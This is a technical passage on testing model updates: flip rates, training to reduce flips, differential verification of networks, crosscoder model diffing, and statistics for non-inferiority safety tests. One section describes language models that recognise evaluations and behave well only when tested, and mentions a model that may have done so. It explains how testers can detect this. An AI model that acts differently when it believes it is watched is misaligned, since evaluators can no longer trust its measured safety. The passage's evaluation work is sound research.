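Sheng and Lu's study, published in August 2026, measures how common negative flips are in real releases. It covers six updates to open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The five main comparisons use models of seven to nine billion parameters. The sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, is a special case because the new model is so much stronger. The study tested each pair on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and the harder GPQA), mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP).

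| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points | Flip rate over old successes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

The ranges cover the five main updates. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, and negative flips occurred in all 30. Some of these flips were on easy problems. When asked how much a teacher earns in a week from five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425, but its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, the income from 13 classes instead of 33.

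The highest rates exaggerate the loss of ability. On GPQA the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the old version's right answers were probably lucky. If both versions guessed at random among four options, three-quarters of the old version's right answers would become wrong in the new one. The low rates on GSM8K for four of the five updates, from 2.6% to 8.1%, better indicate how often an update breaks something the old model could actually do. The models are small, date from 2023 to 2025 and answered without an extended reasoning phase, so the figures may not apply to today's largest systems.

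Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to know whether anyone could predict the flips without knowing the right answers. On multiple-choice questions, the new version mostly lost cases about which the old one was already unsure. This was less true for mathematics and hardly true at all for HumanEval. Sheng and Lu then compared several warning signs by how often each ranked a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen non-flip, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old version had got right. In normal use, nobody knows which questions those are, and without that knowledge the score fell to 0.59 to 0.63.

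Measuring how differently the two versions rated each word of the same text often helped for programs and harder mathematics. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

A good warning signal would let an operator send risky requests back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in three cases. For the Gemma update on HumanEval, it repaired 29.4% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. For the Llama update on MBPP, it repaired 30.8% but left accuracy unchanged, because the old version also gave wrong answers where the new one would have been right. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, and the Gemma test had only 17 flips to repair. An operator would have to choose the signal beforehand and keep both versions running.

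### Flips in resistance to attack

A retrained model can still be right on the ordinary inputs its predecessor got right, but fail when someone tampers with them. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied seven image classifiers hardened against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause an error. Even when the replacement classifier was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of test images could be altered to fool it but not the classifier it replaced.

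To count these flips, the researchers searched for a new attack on each version separately. An image counted as a flip if the search found no successful attack on the old version but at least one on the new version. The same issue arises when testing chatbots for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Testers who only replay the prompts that failed against the old version will miss new prompts that work only on the new one.

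Angioni and colleagues also found that a method for reducing ordinary flips can make a model more vulnerable to attack. They fine-tuned the new classifiers with Yan and colleagues' method, which penalizes outputs that differ from the old version's. Over ten updates, the rate of ordinary negative flips fell by 1.6 percentage points on average, but the share of newly vulnerable images rose by 11 points. In the worst case, the error rate under attack rose from 41% to 84%.

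The method may not be the only cause of the higher error under attack, because this fine-tuning used only ordinary images, and that alone could have erased the earlier hardening. When the researchers included attacked images in the training, the average error under attack still rose by 4.4 points. Their own variant, which also holds the network close to the more robust new model, kept robustness almost unchanged and reduced ordinary flips by 1 point. Anyone who trains for fewer flips therefore has to repeat the security tests afterwards.

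### Training the new version to flip less

Yan and colleagues' method, called focal distillation, adds a penalty to the new version's ordinary training error. For each training image it is

penalty = (*α* + *β* × [1 if the old version was right, otherwise 0]) × ½ ‖new scores − old scores‖².

The last factor is the squared distance between the two versions' scores for all categories. With the best settings tried, *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, this distance is weighted six times as heavily on images the old version got right as on images it got wrong. In a test with the same network design trained twice on ImageNet, the flip rate over all cases fell from 6.44% to 2.35%.

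Weight interpolation needs no extra term in training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, continue training from the old weights and then mix the two sets:

final weights = *α* × old weights + (1 − *α*) × new weights.

Here *α* is the share of the old version in the mixture, which engineers can adjust after training. The method works because continued training keeps the new weights close to the old ones. If engineers train the new version from a separate starting point, mixtures of the two perform badly.

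An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which cancels some of the randomness of each. Cai and colleagues have the new version generate ten candidate answers, then use the one that the old version scores highest. They tested this on models that turn voice assistant requests into commands.

| Method | Negative flips | Positive flips | Accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44% to 2.35% | 6.39% to 2.12% | 69.7% to 69.5% | Old version's scores for every training image |
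| Ensembles of 16 networks as both versions (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44% to 1.70% | 6.39% to 1.79% | 69.7% to 74.0% | 16 networks in service |
| Choice by the old version (Cai and colleagues) | 3.16% to 0.69% | 4.53% to 2.51% | 87.0% to 87.5% | Both versions in service, ten candidates per request |
| Weight interpolation (Schumann and colleagues) | 3.3% to 1.4% | 4.9% to 3.0% | 83.4% to 83.4% | New version must start from the old weights |

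Each cell compares plain retraining with the method, as a share of all cases. The positive flips follow from the published error rates, because

new error rate − old error rate = negative flips − positive flips.

This equation limits all such methods. If a method leaves the new version's accuracy unchanged, each negative flip it prevents also means one fewer positive flip, so one more old error remains. In the table, weight interpolation reduces both kinds of flip by 1.9 points. In another of Yan and colleagues' tests, where the update moved to a larger network, focal distillation prevented negative flips on 2.0% of images but lost positive flips on 2.7%, so the new version was less accurate than it would have been with plain retraining.

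Leaving the old errors out of the penalty didn't work well. When Yan and colleagues applied the pull only to images that the old version had classified correctly, negative flips fell only to 5.25%. If the factory's update is meant to detect people whom the old version missed, distillation has a serious drawback, because it would pull the new version back towards those misses. The engineers should therefore measure the positive flips in the same slices as the negative ones.

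The results also vary between tasks. Distillation barely helped Cai and colleagues with grammatical analysis, because the old version was already so accurate on the training data that imitating it added little. For a model that sorts news articles, weight interpolation after adding a new category gave 3.6% negative flips, compared with 3.5% for ordinary retraining. Letting the old version choose among candidates would be useless for the vehicle, because there are only two possible outputs and the old version would make every decision.

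Sheng and Lu mention two other approaches. Echterhoff and others (2024) train a compatibility adapter between two versions of a language model, which requires additional training. Ricci and others (2026) try to preserve the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival. Cases with a small margin flip most easily.

The factory could also run both versions and brake if either detects a person. On the test data, this would miss only the 5 close-range people whom both versions miss, so there would be no negative flips in those scenes. But the vehicle would brake needlessly in 470 scenes, compared with 390 for the old version and 275 for the new one, and needless braking matters in a convoy. The vehicle would also need enough computing power to run two networks.

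### Leaked tests

Engineers can leak information about the test images through their own decisions, so checking the training files for copies of those images doesn't rule out every leak.

Engineers are most tempted to leak test data into training when they repair flips. Having found 20 close-range scenes that the new version fails, they could add them to the training set and train again. The retrained network would probably fail few of those scenes, but the engineers couldn't tell whether it had learned to detect crouching people or had memorized the recordings. If they use the scenes for training, they have to film similar ones for the test, with different people in different places.

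Choosing among several candidates has a weaker effect of the same kind. Suppose the engineers train ten new versions that differ only in their random seeds, and each has a true miss rate of 2.5% for people at close range. By Jordan's formula, their counts of misses on 1,000 scenes would vary around 25 with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The lowest of the ten counts would average about 20, so reporting it would understate the miss rate by about a fifth. The engineers can avoid this by choosing a version on one set of scenes and reporting its results on another set they haven't used before.

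Tests for language models are often public. A benchmark that appears between two releases may be in the new version's training data but cannot be in the old version's. If it has leaked, it adds positive flips and hides negative ones. Testers can write new questions of the same kind, or change the numbers in a published problem, and see whether the new version keeps its lead. Material from floor trials can leak too. If pictures of the test dummy are in the training set, the vehicle may learn to stop for the dummy's grey overalls, and a successful trial is then little evidence that it will stop for people.

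### Models that recognise tests

An advanced language model may recognise a test even if it has never seen the questions, as Astra may have done in AISI's simulated scenarios. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then

measured rate of harm = (1 − share of tests recognised) × true rate of harm.

Suppose both versions do no harm when they recognise a test. The old version does harm in 4% of real situations and recognises 10% of tests, so its measured rate of harm is 3.6%. The new version does harm in 5% of real situations but recognises half the tests, so its measured rate is 2.5%. It looks safer because it recognises more tests. The error can also go the other way, since a model that takes a scenario for a game may do harm that it wouldn't do if it believed the consequences were real.

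Testers can reduce the problem by building scenarios from real requests, with the untidy files and half-finished conversations that invented tests usually lack. They can also run each scenario twice on both versions, once unchanged and once with an added sentence saying that it is a test. If the sentence changes the new version's behaviour much more than the old one's, the difference between their scores is unreliable. If it changes nothing, the model may behave the same way in tests and in real use, or it may have already recognised the unchanged scenario as a test. Testers cannot tell which from the answers alone, so they have a reason to examine the models' internal activity as well.

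## Comparing the two models from the inside

Engineers can also compare the weights and internal activity of the two networks. Formal methods produce proofs that cover every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody thought to test, but so far these proofs work only on small networks. Engineers can use interpretability methods to look for things that the new version has learned to represent and the old one has not.

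### Bounding the difference between two outputs

Suppose the old version detects a worker in a recorded image. Testers can try thousands of slightly lighter or darker copies and still miss the one copy on which the new version fails. Differential verification tries to prove that no such copy exists. Let *f* be the old version, *f*′ the new one and *X* a region of inputs, such as all copies in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 3 grey levels. The aim is to prove that

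|*f*′(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < *ε* for every *x* in *X*.

If the engineers prove this with *ε* = 0.05 and the vehicle brakes at a score of 0.5, it will still brake for every image in *X* that the old version scores at 0.55 or more.

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates such a proof with a single neuron that multiplies its input *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, by 2 in one version and by 2.1 in the other, here taken as the new one. Bounding each version separately gives −2 to 2 for the old and −2.1 to 2.1 for the new, so the difference lies between −4.1 and 4.1. This range is correct but too wide to be useful, because it allows for the new version receiving 1 while the old one receives −1. Both versions actually receive the same input, so the difference is 2.1*x* − 2*x* = 0.1*x*, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

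Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Bounding each output separately now gives a difference between −2 and 2.1. The engineers can tighten this by splitting the region at zero. For negative *x*, both outputs are zero, so the difference is zero. For positive *x*, the ReLU changes nothing and the difference is again 0.1*x*. The exact bound is therefore 0 to 0.1.

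The tool ReluDiff goes through both networks layer by layer and pairs each neuron with its counterpart. Every connection passes on a difference of

(difference so far) × (new weight) + (old value) × (change in weight).

Suppose the neuron above feeds the next one through a weight of 3 in the old version and 2.9 in the new. For *x* between 0 and 1, the first term ranges from 0 to 0.29 and the second from −0.2 to 0, so their sum lies between −0.2 and 0.29. The true difference is 6.09*x* − 6*x* = 0.09*x*, so the calculated range is more than five times too wide. Keeping *x* in the formulas avoids this overestimate, but ReluDiff often has to replace them with plain numbers when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. The errors then grow from layer to layer. If the final bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the region and analyzes each part.

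### Results on rounded networks

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks. Forty-five belong to ACAS Xu, a set of 300-neuron networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. The others recognise handwritten digits or detect from a phone's sensors whether its owner is walking or sitting, and the largest has 4,096 neurons. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while no competing tool proved more than 413. On the largest network, however, it proved only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could change by 3 grey levels.

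*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightened the bounds by keeping more of the formulas after each ReLU, so that some errors cancel out in later layers. It was up to 1,000 times as fast and up to five times as accurate as its predecessor. In one test on the largest digit network, where 24 pixels could take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 cases and an improved version of ReluDiff proved one.

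In both sets of experiments, the new version was the old network with its weights rounded from 32 bits to 16, which typically changes a weight by less than 0.1%. Retraining can change weights far more. Both tools pair neurons by position, so the two networks need the same layout. If the new network is trained from a new random start, a neuron in a different position may do the same job, so this pairing helps little. A factory that wants such a proof should therefore continue training from the old weights.

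### Similar scores, different decisions

Two versions can give almost the same score and still decide differently if that score is close to the braking threshold. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, found that tracking the differences between two networks does not help to prove that they always choose the same category. Somewhere in the input region being checked, the old version may score its top category only barely above the second, and even a tiny reduction in that lead could reverse the choice.

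Their alternative requires agreement only where the old version is confident. If a network gives a category a probability of at least *δ*, that category's raw score leads every rival's by at least

ln( *δ* / (1 − *δ*) ).

When the old version is 90% confident in its choice, that choice's raw score leads every other score by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the engineers can prove that no raw score changes by more than 1, the lead shrinks by at most 2, so the new version makes the same choice. A tool by Teuber and colleagues certified more than four times as many cases of this kind as a leading general-purpose verifier. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, compared before and after some weights were removed, the tool was more than 300 times as fast at the median.

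Proving that two versions agree does not prove that either is safe. If the old version confidently misses people lying on the floor, a new version that agrees with it will miss them too. The factory should therefore try to prove agreement only for daytime conditions where it has other evidence that the old version was safe. The update is meant to change the model's behavior at night.

### Reusing an old proof

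Engineers may already have proved a safety property of the old version, for instance that its steering output always stays within set limits. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) examines how much of such a proof they can keep after fine-tuning. The old proof assigns each layer a box, which is a lower and an upper limit for every neuron in that layer. Every permitted input produces values inside the first box, values inside each box produce values inside the next, and the last box contains only safe outputs.

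After fine-tuning, the engineers check that each new layer still maps the values in its box into the next box. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel. If one fails, the engineers can enlarge the box that the layer's outputs no longer fit and see whether the values fall back inside one of the later boxes. In the worst case, they have to redo the whole proof.

A precise calculation can show that an old proof still holds when a rough estimate cannot. In one example, the old box limits a neuron to values between 0 and 12. When the range of inputs grows slightly, a quick estimate puts the neuron's upper limit at 12.4, outside the box. An exact calculation gives 6.2, which is inside the box, so the old proof still holds.

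Cheng and Yan tried their method on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that uses a camera to follow a track. For four successive fine-tuned versions, the new proof took between 4% and 38% of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The paper's headline figure of 0.16% is for a case where the range of inputs was widened but the weights stayed the same.

Verification tools could not handle the whole network, so Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the image-processing convolutions, and froze the convolutions during fine-tuning. The proof therefore covers a range of internal signals, which they set from values recorded on the track plus a buffer. Software can detect signals outside that range while the vehicle drives. In the factory, night images might well produce such signals, and a daytime proof would not cover them until the engineers extended it.

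*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses steps from the old model's proof to verify the new one. Many verifiers, when they cannot settle a property, choose a neuron and treat positive and negative inputs to its ReLU as separate cases, repeating this until they have settled every case. IVAN records which splits helped with the old version and starts from them for the new one. In the best case, this reduced verification time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu networks.

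These new versions were again copies with rounded weights. As a harder test, the researchers changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives the speed-up over starting from scratch, so a value below 1 means reuse was slower.

| Network | Neurons | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
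| Small photographs, standard | 4,852 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Small photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Small photographs, deep | 6,756 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Ugare and colleagues consider even the 2% change larger overall than that of practical fine-tuning, which often affects some layers more than others. The results in the table may therefore be too pessimistic for a real update, but neither experiment involved retraining. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines a related shortcut, which reuses parts of a proof for further questions about the same network. The savings varied widely and were sometimes zero, so engineers should try such a shortcut on a few cases before relying on it.

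If IVAN saves no time, the engineers lose only computing time. A proof it completes is as strong as one made from scratch. If the property is false and the verifier finishes, it finds an input on which the new version fails, and the engineers can add that input to their tests.

### What a proof covers

Nobody can write a formula for "an image with a person in it", so proofs about image networks usually cover small changes to particular pictures. Teuber and colleagues repeat the objection that the regions defined by these changes may not be meaningful in practice. The factory could prove that the new version detects the workers in 1,000 stored images under any slight change of brightness, and the new version could still miss a worker in an unfamiliar posture.

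The size of the networks is the other obstacle. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies proofs that relate two runs of one network, and describes this area as much underexplored. Its test problems still come from ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The vehicle's camera images are much larger, so a proof about its whole network is probably out of reach for now.

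The factory could still follow Cheng and Yan by freezing the image-processing layers and proving a property of the remaining layers. The safety case would then have to state that property exactly, for example "for all internal signals within the recorded daytime range, the new score differs from the old by less than 0.05". The proof's input manifest would list both sets of weights. The proof would support only that claim and would not cover night images, other signals or the braking software.

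### Reading the difference in activations

Large language models have billions of weights, far more than the networks in these proofs. Researchers compare two such models by looking for differences in what they represent internally, a method called model diffing. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Testers can run both versions on the same text and subtract one version's activations from the other's.

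*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that after narrow fine-tuning, the difference between the two models' activations contains clearly readable traces of the training. These traces could help a tester who has both models but not the new training data. For example, if the fine-tune taught a model to give risky financial advice, a tester who found a trace related to investment would know to ask the model about it. The difference may be harder to read after an update with many kinds of data. If the update shifts the activations in one direction on medical questions and in the opposite direction on legal ones, the average difference can be zero even though the model has changed on both.

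### Crosscoders and false discoveries

A crosscoder separates such mixed changes. It is an additional network that learns a list of features, which are recurring patterns in the activations, and rebuilds both models' activations from the same features:

old activations ≈ *a*₁*o*₁ + *a*₂*o*₂ + …

new activations ≈ *a*₁*n*₁ + *a*₂*n*₂ + …

Here *a*₁ is how active the first feature is on the current token, which is the same for both models. The lists *o*₁ and *n*₁ are what the feature contributes in the old and new models. If *o*₁ is close to zero and *n*₁ is not, only the new model appears to use the feature.

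Some of these apparently new features were there all along. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), which compares a base language model with its chat version, traces one cause to the way crosscoders learn. A crosscoder should explain each token with only a few features, and a common way to achieve this is to penalize the size of their contributions. In a simplified case with one feature, training chooses the recorded contribution *d* that minimizes

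(*c* − *d*)² + *λd*,

where *c* is the true contribution, *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *d* cannot be negative. The best choice is *c* − *λ*/2, or zero if that is negative. Suppose *λ* is 0.4 and a feature contributes 0.15 in the old version and 1 in the new. The crosscoder then records 0 and 0.8, so the feature looks new although the update only strengthened it.

A tester who believed this result could misread the old version's service record. If a feature linked to obeying harmful instructions is new, that record contains no evidence about it, but if the feature has only become stronger, past incidents may already show what it does. The paper gives reasons why another kind of crosscoder, BatchTopK, which directly limits the number of active features and keeps only the strongest, might avoid the error.

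*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies BatchTopK to models with different designs, which matters when a company replaces its model with one from another supplier. It compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair, the researchers trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and chatbot conversations.

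They then had Claude Opus 4.1 describe each feature, based on the texts that activated it most. If a description suggested a difference in behaviour, they steered the model, changing its activations along the feature's direction as it ran, and checked whether its answers changed.

Steering can show that a feature has no effect even though its description sounds important. But the researchers steered only the features whose descriptions looked relevant, so steering would not have caught a dangerous feature whose description sounded harmless. A crosscoder may also miss differences outside the layer it reads, or behaviour that its training text never triggers. For example, a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens will probably not appear in 100 million tokens of training text, and if it doesn't, the crosscoder cannot learn a feature for behaviour that depends on it.

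### From a feature to a test

Steering could help testers who suspect that the new version behaves well only because it recognises tests. They could look for a feature that is active in invented scenarios but not in real requests, then suppress it and repeat the tests. If the measured rate of harm rises from, say, 2.5% to 4.8%, the cause could still be general damage from steering, so the testers should also suppress several unrelated features by the same amount for comparison. If the rate stays near 2.5% for those, recognition of tests is a likely explanation for the good result. If suppressing the suspected feature changes nothing, they may have chosen the wrong one.

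The engineers could train a crosscoder on the factory vehicle's two camera networks, although the experiments above all used language models. If it finds a feature that only the new version seems to use and that is most active on high-visibility vests, they would have a reason to test both versions on people without vests first. However, the new version may simply detect vests in addition to everything the old one used. If the crosscoder finds no new features, the engineers still have to run every planned test.

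## How much testing shows that no hazard got worse

In the factory's planned tests, the new version had 200 positive and 100 negative flips in all 20,000 scenes, and 5 positive and 20 negative flips in the 1,000 scenes with a person close to the vehicle. These counts depend partly on chance, and other recordings from the same floor would have given somewhat different ones. The engineers therefore have to work out which conclusions would still hold.

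### Testing the flips

Both versions ran on the same scenes, so each scene gives a pair of results. Scenes that both versions pass, or both fail, don't help to show which is better. If the versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be negative as positive, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how uneven the split is. With *b* negative flips and *c* positive ones,

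statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

For all scenes this gives 100² / 300 = 33.3. If the two versions were equally good, the result would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and would reach 33.3 about once in 100 million comparisons. The new version is almost certainly better on average over scenes like these.

Near people there are only 25 flips, few enough for an exact calculation. A fair coin tossed 25 times splits 20 to 5, or more unevenly, with a probability of about 0.004 (the two-sided *p*-value, which counts both directions). The new version adds failures in 15 of 1,000 scenes, or 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of

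√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ) / *n* ≈ 0.5 points.

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.5 points. The update is therefore clearly better overall but worse near people.

The exact test is conservative when flips are few. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and here gives 0.0025. The choice of test matters only for borderline results. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes two language models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. McNemar's usual approximation gives *p* = 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054, so the difference is significant at the 0.05 level only under the approximation.

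Comparing scene by scene also detects smaller losses than comparing two averages. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided exact test to language models compressed to run faster. Storing some of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's internal values at lower precision lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. By this test, an equally good model would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of losing that much. The compression flipped 9.0% of the model's answers, but another compressed copy flipped 8.7% with no measurable loss, so the number of flips alone could not have identified the worse model. Even rerunning the original model, or moving it to different hardware or software, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of answers.

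### When a test finds no difference

Suppose the engineers had filmed only 100 close-range scenes. At the same rates, they would expect two negative flips and perhaps one positive. The exact two-sided test cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six flips, even if all of them are negative. About 99 times in 100, the result would be "no significant difference", although the new version misses two and a half times as many people as the old one.

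A small test is therefore an easy way to get a reassuring result. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* makes the same point about medical trials, where recruiting fewer patients makes a statistically insignificant result more likely without making the treatments more alike. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional *p*-value can provide evidence only against the hypothesis of no difference, never for it. Kübler and colleagues' test has the same limit, and they acknowledge that a model that barely passes may still be slightly worse.

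The engineers therefore have to reverse the burden of proof, assuming that the new version is unacceptably worse and approving it only if the data rule that out.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

Let *D* be the new version's failure rate minus the old one's. A superiority test tries to reject the hypothesis that *D* is zero or more. A non-inferiority test tries to reject the hypothesis that *D* is at least the margin Δ. In practice, the engineers calculate an interval for *D* and see where it lies. With the hazard table's daytime margin of 0.2 points, five results are possible:

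| 95% interval for *D*, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to −0.1 | Better than the old version |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | Not worse by as much as the margin |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Worse, but by less than the margin |
| −0.3 to 0.5 | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Worse by more than the margin |

The last row shows the factory's result near people. The whole interval lies above 0.2, so testing more scenes of the same kind is unlikely to make this version pass.

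In the middle row, the retrained model passes the non-inferiority test although the same data show that it is worse than its predecessor. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a similar case for a drug. At 10,000 close encounters a year, a margin of 0.2 percentage points allows up to 20 more missed stops, and the people who walk the floor should probably be told the margin as a number of missed stops.

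Margins from drug trials are a poor model for the factory. The FDA's largest possible margin is the existing drug's entire advantage over a placebo, and the margin chosen is usually some part of that. This suits a trial meant to show that a new drug works at all, but it would be far too lenient for braking. The old version stops for 99% of people and a vehicle without it stops for none, so a rule that required the new version to keep only half of that benefit would allow it to miss about half the people. The FDA states that its guidance gives no recommendations on using non-inferiority trials to evaluate safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does cover "non-inferior safety", meaning that a treatment does not increase the risk of a harmful reaction by an unacceptable amount.

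The draft also warns about insensitive trials. Carelessness blurs the difference between two treatments, which tends to hide a real benefit in a superiority trial but tends to get a worse treatment approved in a non-inferiority trial. If half of the factory's close-range scenes show someone standing upright in good light, whom both versions always detect, a loss of 0.4 points in the harder half shrinks to 0.2 overall. The engineers can check their test by including a deliberately weakened copy of the old version. If the results don't distinguish that copy from the original, the test can't show that the new version is no worse.

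### How much a missed person counts

The new version fails in 15 more scenes near people and 115 fewer elsewhere. Suppose a failure near a person counts *w* times as much as a needless stop. The new version's total risk is higher if

15 × *w* > 115,

which is true once *w* exceeds about 7.7. Most people would put a missed person far above that, and would conclude that the update raises total risk even though it fails less often.

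This threshold applies to the test set, in which 5% of scenes show a person close by. If only 1% of the scenes the vehicle meets on the floor do, it avoids more needless stops for each person it misses, and the threshold rises to about 40.

Weighting also changes how certain the result is. With *w* = 20 and the test set's own mixture of scenes, total risk rises by 185 units, from 590 to 775, with a 95% interval of −13 to 383. The interval is wide because nearly all the uncertainty comes from 25 flips. It includes zero, so the weighted total alone doesn't establish that risk rose, but the close-range scenes on their own show a clear loss. This is a reason to test grave hazards separately and use the total to judge trade-offs.

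### How many cases

Each negative flip, a case that only the old version gets right, scores +1. Each positive flip, a case that only the new version gets right, scores −1, and every other case scores 0. If both versions are equally safe and a share *f* of the cases flips, the scores have mean zero and variance *f*, so the standard error of the measured difference over *n* cases is √(*f* / *n*).

The engineers want at most a 5% chance of approving a version that is worse by the full margin. That requires the measured difference to lie at least 1.645 standard errors below Δ. They also want an equally safe version to pass 80% of the time (the test's power), which requires another 0.842 standard errors. So Δ must equal 2.487 standard errors, and

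*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *f* / Δ².

If 1% of cases flip and the margin is 0.2 percentage points, the test needs 6.18 × 0.01 / 0.002², or about 15,500, paired cases. Kotawala uses a similar formula to find how many questions a benchmark needs to distinguish two models.

| Share of cases that flip | Margin 0.1 points | Margin 0.2 points | Margin 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30,900 | 7,700 | 1,200 |
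| 1% | 61,800 | 15,500 | 2,500 |
| 2.5% | 154,600 | 38,600 | 6,200 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of test cases needed. Training methods that reduce churn lower that number, since fewer flips mean less noise. The stricter 2.5% error rate that both drug agencies use raises it from 15,500 to about 19,600. If the new version is actually 0.2 points better, about 3,900 cases are enough instead of 15,500, because its true result is twice as far from the margin.

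The factory has 1,000 close-range scenes. Even if only 1% of them flipped, an equally safe version would pass the 0.2-point test only about one time in six. The engineers must either collect many more scenes or admit that they can only rule out losses of about 0.8 points or more. They should make this calculation when they set the margin.

Standard calculators can underestimate how many test cases are needed to compare two models. Kotawala shows that a common shortcut, which takes the number for two separate samples and reduces it for the correlation between the models, often gives about half the number needed. For models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, three widely used tools and formulas lead to 515 cases, but 1,028 are needed.

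Removing cases whose results are unlikely to change can shrink a test while losing few of the flips. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved a large benchmark and kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model later caused. The other 11% to 14% are a worry for a safety test, because they occurred on questions the model had seemed to answer consistently. Dropping cases also enlarges every difference measured in percentage points, so the engineers would have to rescale the margin.

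### Scenes that belong together

The formula assumes that every scene adds independent information. Suppose the 1,000 close-range scenes show 100 workers in ten scenes each, and all 20 negative flips come from four workers whom the new version misses five times each. The engineers then have closer to four independent observations than 20.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, handle this by adding up the results within each cluster (here, each worker) and measuring how much the cluster totals vary. For the difference between two failure rates, the standard error becomes

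√( Σ (net flips of worker *i* − expected net flips)² ) / *n*,

where net flips are negative minus positive flips, and the expected number is 0.15 for a worker with ten scenes. If the five positive flips come from five other workers, the standard error doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 points, and the interval widens from 0.5–2.5 to about −0.5 to 3.5. The increase is no longer significant. With so few affected workers, even this interval is rough.

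The four workers are still at risk because the vehicle misses them repeatedly, and the engineers should find out why before they run another test. The interval is wide because the engineers don't know how many other people resemble those four. They can narrow it by filming new people, but not by filming the same ones again. If they plan on ten scenes per worker, and the correlation between one worker's scenes is 0.2, the number of cases required grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 15,500 to about 43,000.

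Clustering also affects language-model tests. Kotawala found that, among the ten leading models on one large benchmark, four of the nine pairs next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate reliably. Treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters raised the number to six.

### Twenty hazards at once

Suppose the safety case lists twenty hazards and the engineers test each one for harm at the 5% level. Even if the new version is exactly as safe as the old one, the chance of at least one false alarm is

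1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%,

assuming the tests are independent.

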